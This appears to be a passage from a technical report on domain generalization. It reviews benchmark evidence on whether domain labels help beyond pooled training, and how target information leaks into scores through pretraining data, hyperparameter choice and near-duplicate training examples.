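The score of about 52% is an average over three rounds, with each coloured domain as the target once. When the target is the domain where colour predicts the label correctly 10% of the time, colour is right in 85% of the pooled source data, so pooled training relies on colour and scores about 10%. In the other two rounds, that domain is a source and colour is right in only 45% or 50% of the pooled data, so pooled training uses shape and scores about 75%. These scores average about 53%, close to the reported score. Domain labels can therefore make a large difference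 only when the 10% domain is the target, and source validation prevents this by favouring models that rely on colour.

The coloured digits also account for about four fifths of the drop in pooled training's average accuracy when researchers choose settings by leaving out a source domain. Accuracy on the digits fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. They have only two source domains, so leaving one out means choosing settings for models trained on a single domain, and those models have no evidence that the link between colour and label changes across domains.

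### Real-world shifts with many domains

DomainBed's image styles are a somewhat artificial test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could simply label a few cartoons. The WILDS datasets come from practical problems such as detecting tumours at new hospitals and identifying animals at new camera sites. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes only shifts that substantially reduce accuracy and leaves out several that did not, including sentiment classification on Yelp reviews by new users.

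Every WILDS dataset includes domain labels that methods can use in training. Some have far more domains than PACS, such as the 323 cameras in the wildlife dataset and the 120,084 scaffolds (core structures) in the molecular dataset. Standard training still did much worse on the shifted data, and the existing methods that Koh and colleagues tested did not close the gap. A method could narrow the gap without closing it, so this result alone does not show that domain labels are useless. But *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) cites both DomainBed and WILDS for the conclusion that conventional domain generalization methods have not consistently beaten pooled training when researchers choose models fairly.

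### Where later gains came from

Accuracy on the DomainBed datasets has risen since 2020, mostly through techniques that do not need domain labels. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) lists results on five of the datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) for methods that all use the ResNet-50 architecture.

| Method | Uses domain labels to learn features | Average accuracy |
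|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 64.2% |
| DANN | Yes | 62.6% |
| CORAL | Yes | 64.5% |
| mDSDI, which learns both shared and domain-specific features | Yes | 65.1% |
| MIRO, which keeps features close to those of the pretrained network | No | 65.9% |
| SWAD, which averages weights during training | No | 66.9% |
| CORAL with SWAD | Yes | 67.3% |
| DiWA, which averages the weights of many trained networks | No | 68.0% |
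| ERM++ | No | 68.9% |

Adding CORAL, which uses domain labels, raised accuracy by 0.3 points without SWAD and 0.4 points with it. Adding SWAD, which averages a network's weights, raised accuracy by 2.7 points without CORAL and 2.8 points with it. Domain labels thus appear to help a little here, but much less than weight averaging.

ERM++ is pooled training with a better training procedure:

1. Start from a network pretrained with strong image augmentation.
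2. Train the new final layer alone for several hundred steps, so that its initially random weights do not disrupt the pretrained features.
3. Train the whole network until accuracy on held-back source examples stops improving, lower the learning rate, and continue.
4. Repeat the training for the same length of time with the held-back examples included.
5. Average the network's weights over the course of training.

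Teterwak and colleagues removed these components one at a time. Removing weight averaging reduced accuracy the most. They report that average accuracy fell to 65.9% without it, but their figures for the five datasets average 63.9%, so the loss was either 3 or 5 points. Using the older pretrained network lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and leaving out the held-back examples lowered it by 1.2. ERM++ does use domain labels in one minor way, to include equal numbers of images from every source domain in each training batch.

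The choice of pretrained network can matter even more. With a different network design, a vision transformer, ERM++ averaged 65.3% when it started from ImageNet pretraining and 78.6% when it started from DINOv2. Some of that gain may come from pretraining data that resemble the target. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* says it is unclear whether the methods for training on source domains are improving at all, or whether stronger pretraining explains the higher scores.

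Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran a newer comparison on the same five datasets. Their method, High-rate Mixout, temporarily replaces a random 80% of a ResNet-50's convolutional filters with the pretrained versions at each training step. This keeps the network close to its pretrained weights and imitates an average of many networks. It reached an average accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 69.0% for DiWA, 67.8% for pooled training and 67.3% for CORAL. Most of its advantage over pooled training came from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.4%.

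Pooled training scored 3.6 points higher in this comparison than in the table above, with the same network design. Differences in experimental setup can therefore change scores by about ten times the gain from CORAL, so comparing a new method with a baseline from an older paper is risky.

Domain labels also contributed little to more recent gains. Zhu and colleagues reached near-perfect accuracy on PACS with pooled training on the features of a large CLIP model, and Xu and colleagues achieved their gains with generated images.

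### New styles and changed correlations

Methods may also rank differently depending on what changes between domains. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In *diversity shift*, the target data contain features that never occur in training, such as a new drawing style. In *correlation shift*, the same features occur in the training and target data, but the relation between a spurious feature and the label changes, as it does for colour in the coloured digits.

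Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. If $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions and $T$ contains those that occur in both, the shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

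Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the target domain, and half the images in each domain are red. Both colours occur in both domains, so diversity shift is zero. For each colour, the probability of one label falls by 0.8 and that of the other rises by 0.8, so correlation shift is $\frac12\times1.6=0.8$.

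Ye and colleagues estimate these quantities by training a network to tell training examples from test examples and then comparing the distributions of its features. For a set of coloured digits with the same difference in reliability as in the example, they obtained 0.67 instead of 0.8. The estimate requires labelled target data, so researchers can use it to classify benchmarks, but developers cannot use it to predict the kind of shift in an unseen domain.

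They then compared pooled training with 15 other methods. The table shows the measured shifts and, for each dataset, the best result among methods that use domain labels.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Pooled training | Best method with domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5% | 81.8% (VREx) |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3% | 63.8% (CORAL, MMD) |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6% | 42.0% (IRM) |
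| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 94.7% | 95.5% (ERDG) |
| Coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9% | 60.2% (IRM) |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2% | 87.5% (GroupDRO, Mixup) |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1% | 73.3% (IRM) |

VREx penalizes differences in risk between domains, and ERDG is a variant of adversarial feature matching. The estimate for Camelyon17 is very uncertain (±0.80) and exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1, but the usual domain generalization datasets clearly show mostly diversity shift. DomainNet, which is not in the table, scored 0.43 for diversity and 0.08 for correlation. Ye and colleagues say that domain generalization research has implicitly assumed distinct domains. They regard this as a major difference from OOD generalization, which they consider more general.

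Each method received an overall score so that methods could be compared across datasets. A method gained one point for every dataset on which it beat pooled training by more than pooled training's standard error, and lost one point for every dataset on which it fell short by more than that.

| Method | Needs domain labels | Score on four diversity-shift datasets | Score on three correlation-shift datasets |
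|---|---|---|---|
| RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most | No | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet, which reduces reliance on style | No | +1 | −2 |
| MMD | Yes | +2 | −1 |
| Pooled training | No | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | Yes | −1 | 0 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | −1 | +1 |
| VREx | Yes | −1 | +1 |

Only two methods outscored pooled training under correlation shift, and both use domain labels. Three methods outscored it under diversity shift, two of which do not need domain labels. This pattern is expected if comparing domains helps mainly by exposing features whose reliability changes.

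The scores exaggerate how consistent the pattern is because they ignore the size of each difference. MMD scored +2 under diversity shift although its average accuracy was lower than pooled training's (69.7% against 70.5%). It beat pooled training by 0.5 points or less on three datasets and trailed it by 4.3 on Terra Incognita. GroupDRO's +1 under correlation shift comes entirely from a gain of 2.6 points on the coloured digits. Among the methods that use domain labels, only IRM, VREx and MMD beat pooled training by a large margin, all on the coloured digits, and Ye and colleagues used target data to choose those models.

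### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

If a spurious feature remains useful in the target domain, a method that removes it will lose accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks either contain spurious features that remain useful in the target domain or contain no spurious features. Their evidence is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the shifted test data.

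The coloured digits show the opposite pattern, because the colour rule beats the shape rule on the sources but does far worse on the target. If colour were right 78% of the time in the target, the colour rule would also beat the shape rule there, and pooled training would look robust even though it relied on an unstable feature. The test penalizes this only if the reliability of colour in the target falls below 75%, the reliability of shape. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a general condition of this kind, which is that the misleading correlations must reverse or become weak enough.

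Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift exposes reliance on spurious features. They found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they examined, so they call those datasets "misspecified" as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. These datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

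Stanford HAI gives a medical example of what such benchmarks can miss. In one collection of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can do well on similar data but miss patients who have not yet been treated. Accuracy on images from another hospital will not reveal the problem if most patients with a collapsed lung there also have tubes.

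In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which higher source accuracy predicts *lower* target accuracy. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up over half of the test set. A deliberate search might find some groups like this by chance, but they also report that the examples in each group had something meaningful in common. This complicates the use of accuracy on the line as a diagnostic, because a benchmark that shows it overall may still contain harmful spurious correlations that do not show up in the average.

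A benchmark on which source and target accuracy do not rise together may still be a poor one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relation between the two accuracies.

### Why domain labels have helped so little

PACS is the easiest to explain because one classifier can be right in all four styles, as in Zhu and colleagues' condition. Domain labels could still help a method learn that classifier from limited data, but better pretrained features have helped far more. Like PACS, Terra Incognita has no measurable correlation shift, but even the best ResNet-50 model above misclassifies about two in five images. The models probably lack features that work at new camera sites, and knowing the camera location of each training image does little to solve that.

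Salaudeen and colleagues explain why methods that remove spurious features gain so little on benchmarks where those features do no harm. By their argument, gains should be larger where the features do harm, as they were on the coloured digits. Domain labels barely helped on CelebA and NICO despite the correlation shift, which seems to contradict this, but the designs of the two tests account for much of the difference.

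In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Gender predicts hair colour correctly for 96% of images in one source domain, 92% in the other and 50% in the target. A model that relied on gender alone would score 50% on the target, but a model trained on the pooled source domains scored 87.2%, so it must have relied mostly on the hair.

In NICO, the task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the background is the spurious feature. The background predicts the correct class for 97.6% of images in one source domain and 95.1% in the other, but only 10% in the target. Pooled training scored 72.1%, which leaves room for improvement. But the background is almost equally predictive in both source domains. Of the 1,640 images in each, it predicts the wrong class for only 40 in one and 80 in the other, so a method that compares the two domains has very little evidence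 that the background is unreliable.

NICO suggests that the lack of variety among source domains is a bigger problem than their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this on the coloured digits by adding a third source domain to two in which colour predicted the label correctly 90% and 80% of the time. When colour was right 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy on the worst domain remained far below the median, because colour was still right 80% of the time on average across the pooled data and predicted the label better than shape. The gap was much smaller when colour was right only 20% of the time in the new domain. That lowered the average to 63%, so even pooled training leads the model to rely on shape.

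More domains of the same kind may therefore add little. On the Amazon reviews, D3G did no better than pooled training, even though it used domain labels from more than a thousand reviewers.

Weak methods are also part of the explanation. On the coloured digits, the domain labels are enough to identify shape as the stable feature, but IRM showed a clear advantage in DomainBed only when its settings were chosen using target data. In the related setting of domain adaptation, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that some established methods did worse than pooled training on datasets with strong spurious correlations, while its own method improved accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds. That method uses a small amount of unlabelled target data, so its gain does not show what source labels alone could achieve.

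The coloured digits suggest that domain labels should help most when the spurious feature is more reliable than the stable one in the pooled data, differs clearly in reliability between the source domains, and becomes less reliable than the stable one in the target. On a natural dataset with these properties, researchers could train the same method twice, once with the true domain labels and once with shuffled ones. If the true labels gave no advantage even with well-chosen settings, the method would be at fault. If they helped, the earlier ties with pooled training would be due mainly to the choice of benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for such datasets where an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual correlations.

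## How target data enter through pretraining and model selection

Stronger pretrained models have raised domain generalization scores more than domain labels have, but they also make it harder to know what the scores measure. A researcher who holds out the sketches in PACS excludes them only from the experiment's own training. The pretrained model may already have learned from many other sketches, including sketches of dogs and giraffes.

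The final model depends on three inputs:

$$\hat f=\text{Train}(S_1,\dots,S_N;\;\theta_0,\;h).$$

Here $S_i$ is the data from source domain $i$, $\theta_0$ the pretrained weights, and $h$ the settings, such as the learning rate. The rule against target data covers only the $S_i$. Information about the target can still enter through $\theta_0$, if the pretraining data resemble the target, or through $h$, if researchers prefer settings that have worked on the target. Both are forms of *leakage*. Unlike the access to target data in domain adaptation, leakage is usually undeclared and often unintended.

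### Training only the last layer

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for leakage from ImageNet, the labelled photograph collection used for pretraining in most of this research. They used the same pretrained ResNet-50 in two ways. *Linear probing* keeps the ImageNet features fixed and trains only the last layer, which combines them into a prediction. *Full fine-tuning* trains the whole network on the source images.

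On OfficeHome, linear probing reached an average accuracy of 67.9% on the held-out domain, compared with 65.5% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning should normally do better when there is enough training data, because it can learn more from the source images. Here, learning more from the source domains made the model worse on the target, so much of what it needed for the target must already have been in the ImageNet features.

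If overlap with ImageNet is the cause, the effect should be strongest on targets that resemble ImageNet. Yu and colleagues measured this resemblance with the Fréchet inception distance, which is small when two sets of images have similar features.

| Target domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real photos | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
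| OfficeHome, product images | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Linear probing won on the three targets closest to ImageNet and lost by a wide margin on the most distant ones. For PACS sketches, the network evidently learned a great deal from the source domains that it had not learned from ImageNet.

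The order also reversed when Yu and colleagues started from weights trained with MoCo-v2, a *self-supervised* method that learns from images without class labels. On OfficeHome, linear probing reached 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for full fine-tuning. They conclude that self-supervised weights leak less because these weights contain no information about which label belongs to which image. They recommend using such weights, or training from scratch, when comparing methods.

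The reversal is weaker evidence than the table because features learned without labels may need more adjustment for any classification task, whether or not the target is familiar. With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, linear probing scored 11.8%, which suggests the features were poorly suited to a linear classifier. Self-supervised pretraining can also include photographs that resemble the target.

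Another explanation does not require any overlap. Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Kumar and colleagues, in which full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features that were already good enough for the target. Such features can be good because the pretraining data contained images similar to the target images, or because the features are useful for images in general. The experiment shows that pretraining contributed much to the target accuracy, but separating these two reasons requires changing the pretraining data.

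### Choosing settings for one target or several

Researchers who choose hyperparameters with source data, as in DomainBed's standard rule, still decide which range to search, and they may base that range on earlier results from the same target domains. This risk is especially high for a benchmark that the whole field has used for years.

Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several target domains. Let $A_k(h)$ be the accuracy on target $k$ with settings $h$. The best average that one choice of settings can achieve on $K$ targets is never higher than the average of the best separate results:

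$$\max_h\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h A_k(h).$$

Suppose one group of settings gives 70% accuracy on clip art and 60% on paintings, while another gives 62% and 68%. A researcher who picks settings separately for each target can report an average of 69%. Using the same settings for both targets gives an average of 65% with either group.

Yu and colleagues measured leakage from target data on DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photographs that differ in background, season and lighting. They trained on three domains, tested on three others, and defined leakage as the gain from choosing settings with target data instead of source data.

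| Target domains | One target at a time | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

These gains are small, but many published methods beat pooled training by no more than a point. Testing on several targets reduces the leakage but doesn't remove it, since researchers can still tune their settings to those targets as a group.

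They then compared ten methods again, using self-supervised weights and, on the two larger datasets, two target domains per model. The weight-averaging method SWAD stayed first. RSC, which suppresses the features that a network relies on most, rose from seventh to second with MoCo-v2 weights, while Fishr, a method that seeks invariance across domains, fell from third to eighth. Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in score, because the methods from fifth to ninth place were within 0.7 points of each other.

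Results under the new protocol did not settle whether domain labels help. CORAL, which uses them, beat pooled training by 1.3 points on the old leaderboard and by 2.1 points with MoCo-v2 weights, but by only 0.1 points when training started from a self-supervised vision transformer.

### Removing a whole style from the pretraining data

CLIP, which learns from images and captions on the web, recognizes objects in drawings and paintings far better than earlier models trained on ImageNet. It could have learned from varied photographs to recognize objects in any style, or it could simply have seen many drawings and paintings during training. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by training CLIP models on data from which they had removed drawings and paintings.

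They distinguish *sample contamination*, in which the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images, from *domain contamination*, in which the training data contain other images in the same style. An earlier study from the same group had removed the near-copies, and CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, so the training data still included the test style.

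To remove the style itself, Mayilvahanan and colleagues took these steps:

1. They started with LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images from which near-duplicates had already been removed.
2. They labelled 19,000 of the images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs with fine texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture as renditions.
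3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the validation images assigned to each class really belonged to it.
4. They sorted the whole collection, keeping 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions and leaving out the uncertain cases.
5. They removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, several of which turned out to be mixed as well.

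They then trained CLIP models from scratch. Each model in the table was trained on 57 million images, and the accuracies are averages over the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million of them replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
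| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the natural images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. The number of training images stayed the same, so the improvement cannot come from extra data. This is much stronger evidence about the effect of a new domain than the earlier experiments provide, because adding domains in those experiments also added images.

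CLIP generalized across styles to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Adding renditions improved accuracy on natural images only slightly, and the benefit soon levelled off. Adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

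These models are small by current standards. But as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the models trained only on natural images stayed at about 40% of the accuracy of ordinary CLIP models on most rendition test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the gap to persist at larger scales, though they did not have enough clean images to test this.

Retraining CLIP for every excluded domain takes a lot of compute. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes an approximation that takes less. It makes an existing CLIP model "unlearn" styles by training it adversarially on DomainNet, while ordinary training on captioned images preserves the model's other abilities. The paper then tests the method on different datasets. Unlearning may leave traces of the removed styles, so the result is less certain than if the model had been trained without them from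 the start.

### How well the pretrained model already knows the answer

Familiar data in the pretraining corpus do not guarantee that a model learned from them. In *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues, the group behind ERM++, compared two ways of predicting which target images a model will classify correctly after training on the source domains. One was the similarity between the target image and its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images. The other was *alignment*, the similarity that CLIP assigns, before any further training, between the image and a caption naming the correct class:

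$$\text{alignment}(I,T)=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}.$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ turn the image $I$ and the caption $T$, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors that CLIP can compare. Alignment predicted accuracy much better than the nearest neighbour did. This is compatible with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result, because the nearest neighbour is a single similar image, whereas they removed an entire style.

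Teterwak and colleagues used alignment scores to split five DomainBed datasets. They discarded images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the class name as text. They divided the rest at a score of 0.21, about where accuracy began to rise steeply. All the methods below started from CLIP.

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
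|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained model | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes target data | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary pooled training made CLIP less accurate on both groups, plausibly because it overwrote useful features. The most successful methods preserve pretrained features or average weights. They scored 10 points higher than pooled training on the poorly aligned images, so the method used on the source domains still matters. CORAL, the only method in the table designed to compare domains, did slightly worse than pooled training.

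Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalize. The drop in accuracy from 84.7% on well-aligned images to 57.1% on poorly aligned ones overstates this reliance, because some poorly aligned images are harder to classify. They often show the object small or among other things, and even the model trained on target data lost 15 points. The gap from that model is a fairer measure, and it grows from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset, accounts for 12.7 of those 18.7 points.

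Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but alignment does not establish whether the pretraining data included a similar image. A model could align an image well without having trained on similar ones because it generalizes, or align an image badly despite having trained on similar ones because their captions were uninformative. The split therefore shows where a model needs to learn more, but it cannot identify which domains were absent from pretraining.

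### Training with no source images at all

*Source-free domain generalization* is the extreme case of relying on pretraining, because the developer has the names of the classes but no source or target images. *PromptStyler* (Cho, Nam and colleagues, 2023) argues that a large pretrained model has probably already been trained on many domains and can stand in for a set of source domains.

Their method uses the fact that CLIP places an image near text that describes it:

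1. Learn 80 invented "words" for use in the phrase "a [word] style of a". Each new word should produce a text vector as unrelated as possible to those of the earlier words.
2. While learning each word, keep "a [word] style of a dog" closer to "dog" than to any other class name, so that the style does not distort the content.
3. Combine every word with every class name, which gives 560 phrases for PACS, and train a linear classifier on their text vectors.
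4. Give the trained classifier the vectors of real images instead of text.

With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this method reached 93.2% on PACS and averaged 74.7% over four datasets. CLIP alone averaged 72.3% when it chose between captions such as "a photo of a dog". Replacing the learned words with random ones lowered the method's average to 72.8%, so most of the modest improvement came from learning the styles.

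Later methods produce the styles differently. In *DPStyler*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2024) generate new styles throughout training. They also found that CLIP's image features still reveal the style, so they added a component meant to remove it. *BatStyler* (2025) addresses a loss of variety in the generated styles when there are many classes.

On Terra Incognita, Cho and colleagues reached 30.5% accuracy, while a method that trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on source images from the dataset reached 48.0%. Cho and colleagues suggest that their result was low because CLIP itself was only 23.8% accurate on these images. Real source domains are still useful when pretraining has not provided what the task needs.

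Source-free domain generalization falls outside this report's working definition because the developer does not train on several source domains. If the pretraining corpus is counted as a huge, unlabelled mixture of sources, the target style is probably part of that mixture, so one cannot call sketches an unseen domain without checking the corpus.

### Data newer than the model

An obvious way to keep test data out of pretraining is to test on data that did not exist when the model was pretrained. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (September 2026) applied this idea to forecasting models, which predict the next values in a series of measurements. They compared six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models that they trained separately on each dataset. All the pretrained models were released before 1 January 2026, and every value to be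 predicted dates from after that day.

The data formed seven groups: daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views; hourly weather, air quality and electricity data; and daily exchange rates. The main error measure is a model's average error divided by that of a simple forecast that repeats earlier values.

Pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups. The best pretrained model's error was lower than the best classical method's by 28% on weekly page views, 26% on daily ones, 17% on monthly ones, and about 13% on weather and air quality. On electricity, the classical method Theta had the lowest error, but the group was too small to prove that it was better. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from any other.

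Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected the regularity or noisiness of the series to explain this pattern, but neither did. The training data stood out instead. The developers of TimesFM, one of the pretrained models, say it was trained mostly on Wikipedia page views up to late 2023, so it had trained on many series of the same kind as the test series, though not on the test values themselves.

To test this explanation, they ranked the six pretrained models on each series and compared the TimesFM models with the Chronos models. Because both were ranked on the same series, TimesFM could not benefit from easier ones. On average, TimesFM ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos on the 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on the other 754. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p<10^{-5}$).

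This supports a modest effect of familiarity. On weekly page views, the best Chronos model also reduced the error by 26% compared with the best classical method, so most of the advantage was not specific to TimesFM. Chronos may have been trained on page views too, since developers often describe their training data only in outline. TimesFM's design might also suit series with sudden bursts, which are common on Wikipedia. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that they found an association but did not demonstrate a mechanism.

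As with the images divided by year and region, whether the 2026 page views are a new domain depends on how domains are defined. They are a new domain if each year is a domain, but more data from a familiar domain if each kind of series is. Using a test set that postdates the pretraining data rules out memorization of the answers, but testing on an unfamiliar kind of series requires excluding that kind from pretraining. Outsiders can arrange such a test only if developers disclose what they trained their models on.

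### Near-duplicates in language-model training data

Language-model benchmarks have a similar problem when the training data contain test questions in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the publicly released training data of the language model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*. These are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach the model how to solve it. For example, a programming exercise about flattening nested lists could duplicate a test question about the same operation even if the two share no lines of code.

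Researchers searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the pretraining data, then used a language model to judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Standard filters mainly detect shared text, and the best of them removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs from CodeForces and even fewer from MBPP.

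When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy on the other half also rose, from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy did not rise on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, so they call the improvement *shallow generalization*. The comparison is inconclusive because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout.

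In a more realistic test, they trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each question in one half of MuSR, a rate based on how often duplicates of MBPP occur in Olmo 3's training data. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because training without duplicates made the model worse. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows what contamination can do but does not show that Olmo 3's original MuSR score was inflated.

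Some benchmarks behaved differently. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, brought almost no improvement. Training on duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on its unseen questions and also on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Training on near-duplicates can therefore teach a more general skill.

In the terms used for images, the benchmark has become a familiar domain. Its remaining questions are new, but they have the same format and require the same kinds of reasoning. A random split into training and test questions therefore measures performance within that domain, even when no test question appears in the training data.

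### The case for broad pretraining

A hospital that needs a reliable diagnostic model has no reason to care whether the model is accurate because it generalizes to unfamiliar images or because it was trained on similar ones. If a model must recognize sketches, training it on sketches is an excellent solution. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their own work, noting that developers can aim to "bring all common tasks in-distribution" instead of building models that generalize beyond the training data. The usefulness of language models suggests that this strategy often succeeds.

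Yu and colleagues agree that developers who want the highest target accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available, but they object to using the resulting scores as evidence of how well a method generalizes from source domains. A method that preserves what the network learned about sketches in pretraining may score higher on sketches than one that learns more from photos, paintings and cartoons, and the ranking could reverse for a style absent from pretraining.

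Broad pretraining also cannot cover everything. Yu and colleagues point to medicine, where privacy and cost limit data collection and shifts between hospitals are common. Teterwak and colleagues expect that large pretrained models will always fail on some specialized data. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that developers who rely on coverage should say so, because the usual theory of learning assumes that training and test data are separate.

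Contamination with copies of test items makes a score misleading for everyone, because the model may fail on new items of the same kind. If the model has seen only other examples from the target domain, this is a problem just for someone who wants to know how it would perform on a domain it has not encountered. The table shows which question each protocol can be used to answer.

| Protocol | Target information that may still enter | Question it answers |
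|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on the source domains | Little, apart from the choice of settings | How well does this method generalize from these sources? |
| Start from self-supervised weights | Unlabelled images that resemble the target | How do methods compare when pretraining supplies features but no class labels? |
| Remove the target's style before pretraining | The few examples that the filter misses | Does large-scale training on other styles carry over to this one? |
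| Start from the strongest model and train on the sources | Any amount, usually unknown | How accurate is the whole system on a target that pretraining covers about as well? |
| Use class names only | Any amount, usually unknown | What can the pretrained model do without source images? |
| Test on data newer than the model | Older data from the same domain | Does the model predict new cases without having memorized them? |
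| Test one model on several targets | Settings tuned to the whole group | Does one choice of settings work across these domains? |

The phrase "about as well" in the fourth row is difficult for a developer to judge. A high score on PACS is a reasonable guide to accuracy on another common drawing style but a poor one for images from a new kind of medical scanner, because the pretraining data probably contain many drawings and no such scans. Before relying on the score, the developer would need to test the model on labelled images from other equipment that is similarly rare in the pretraining data.
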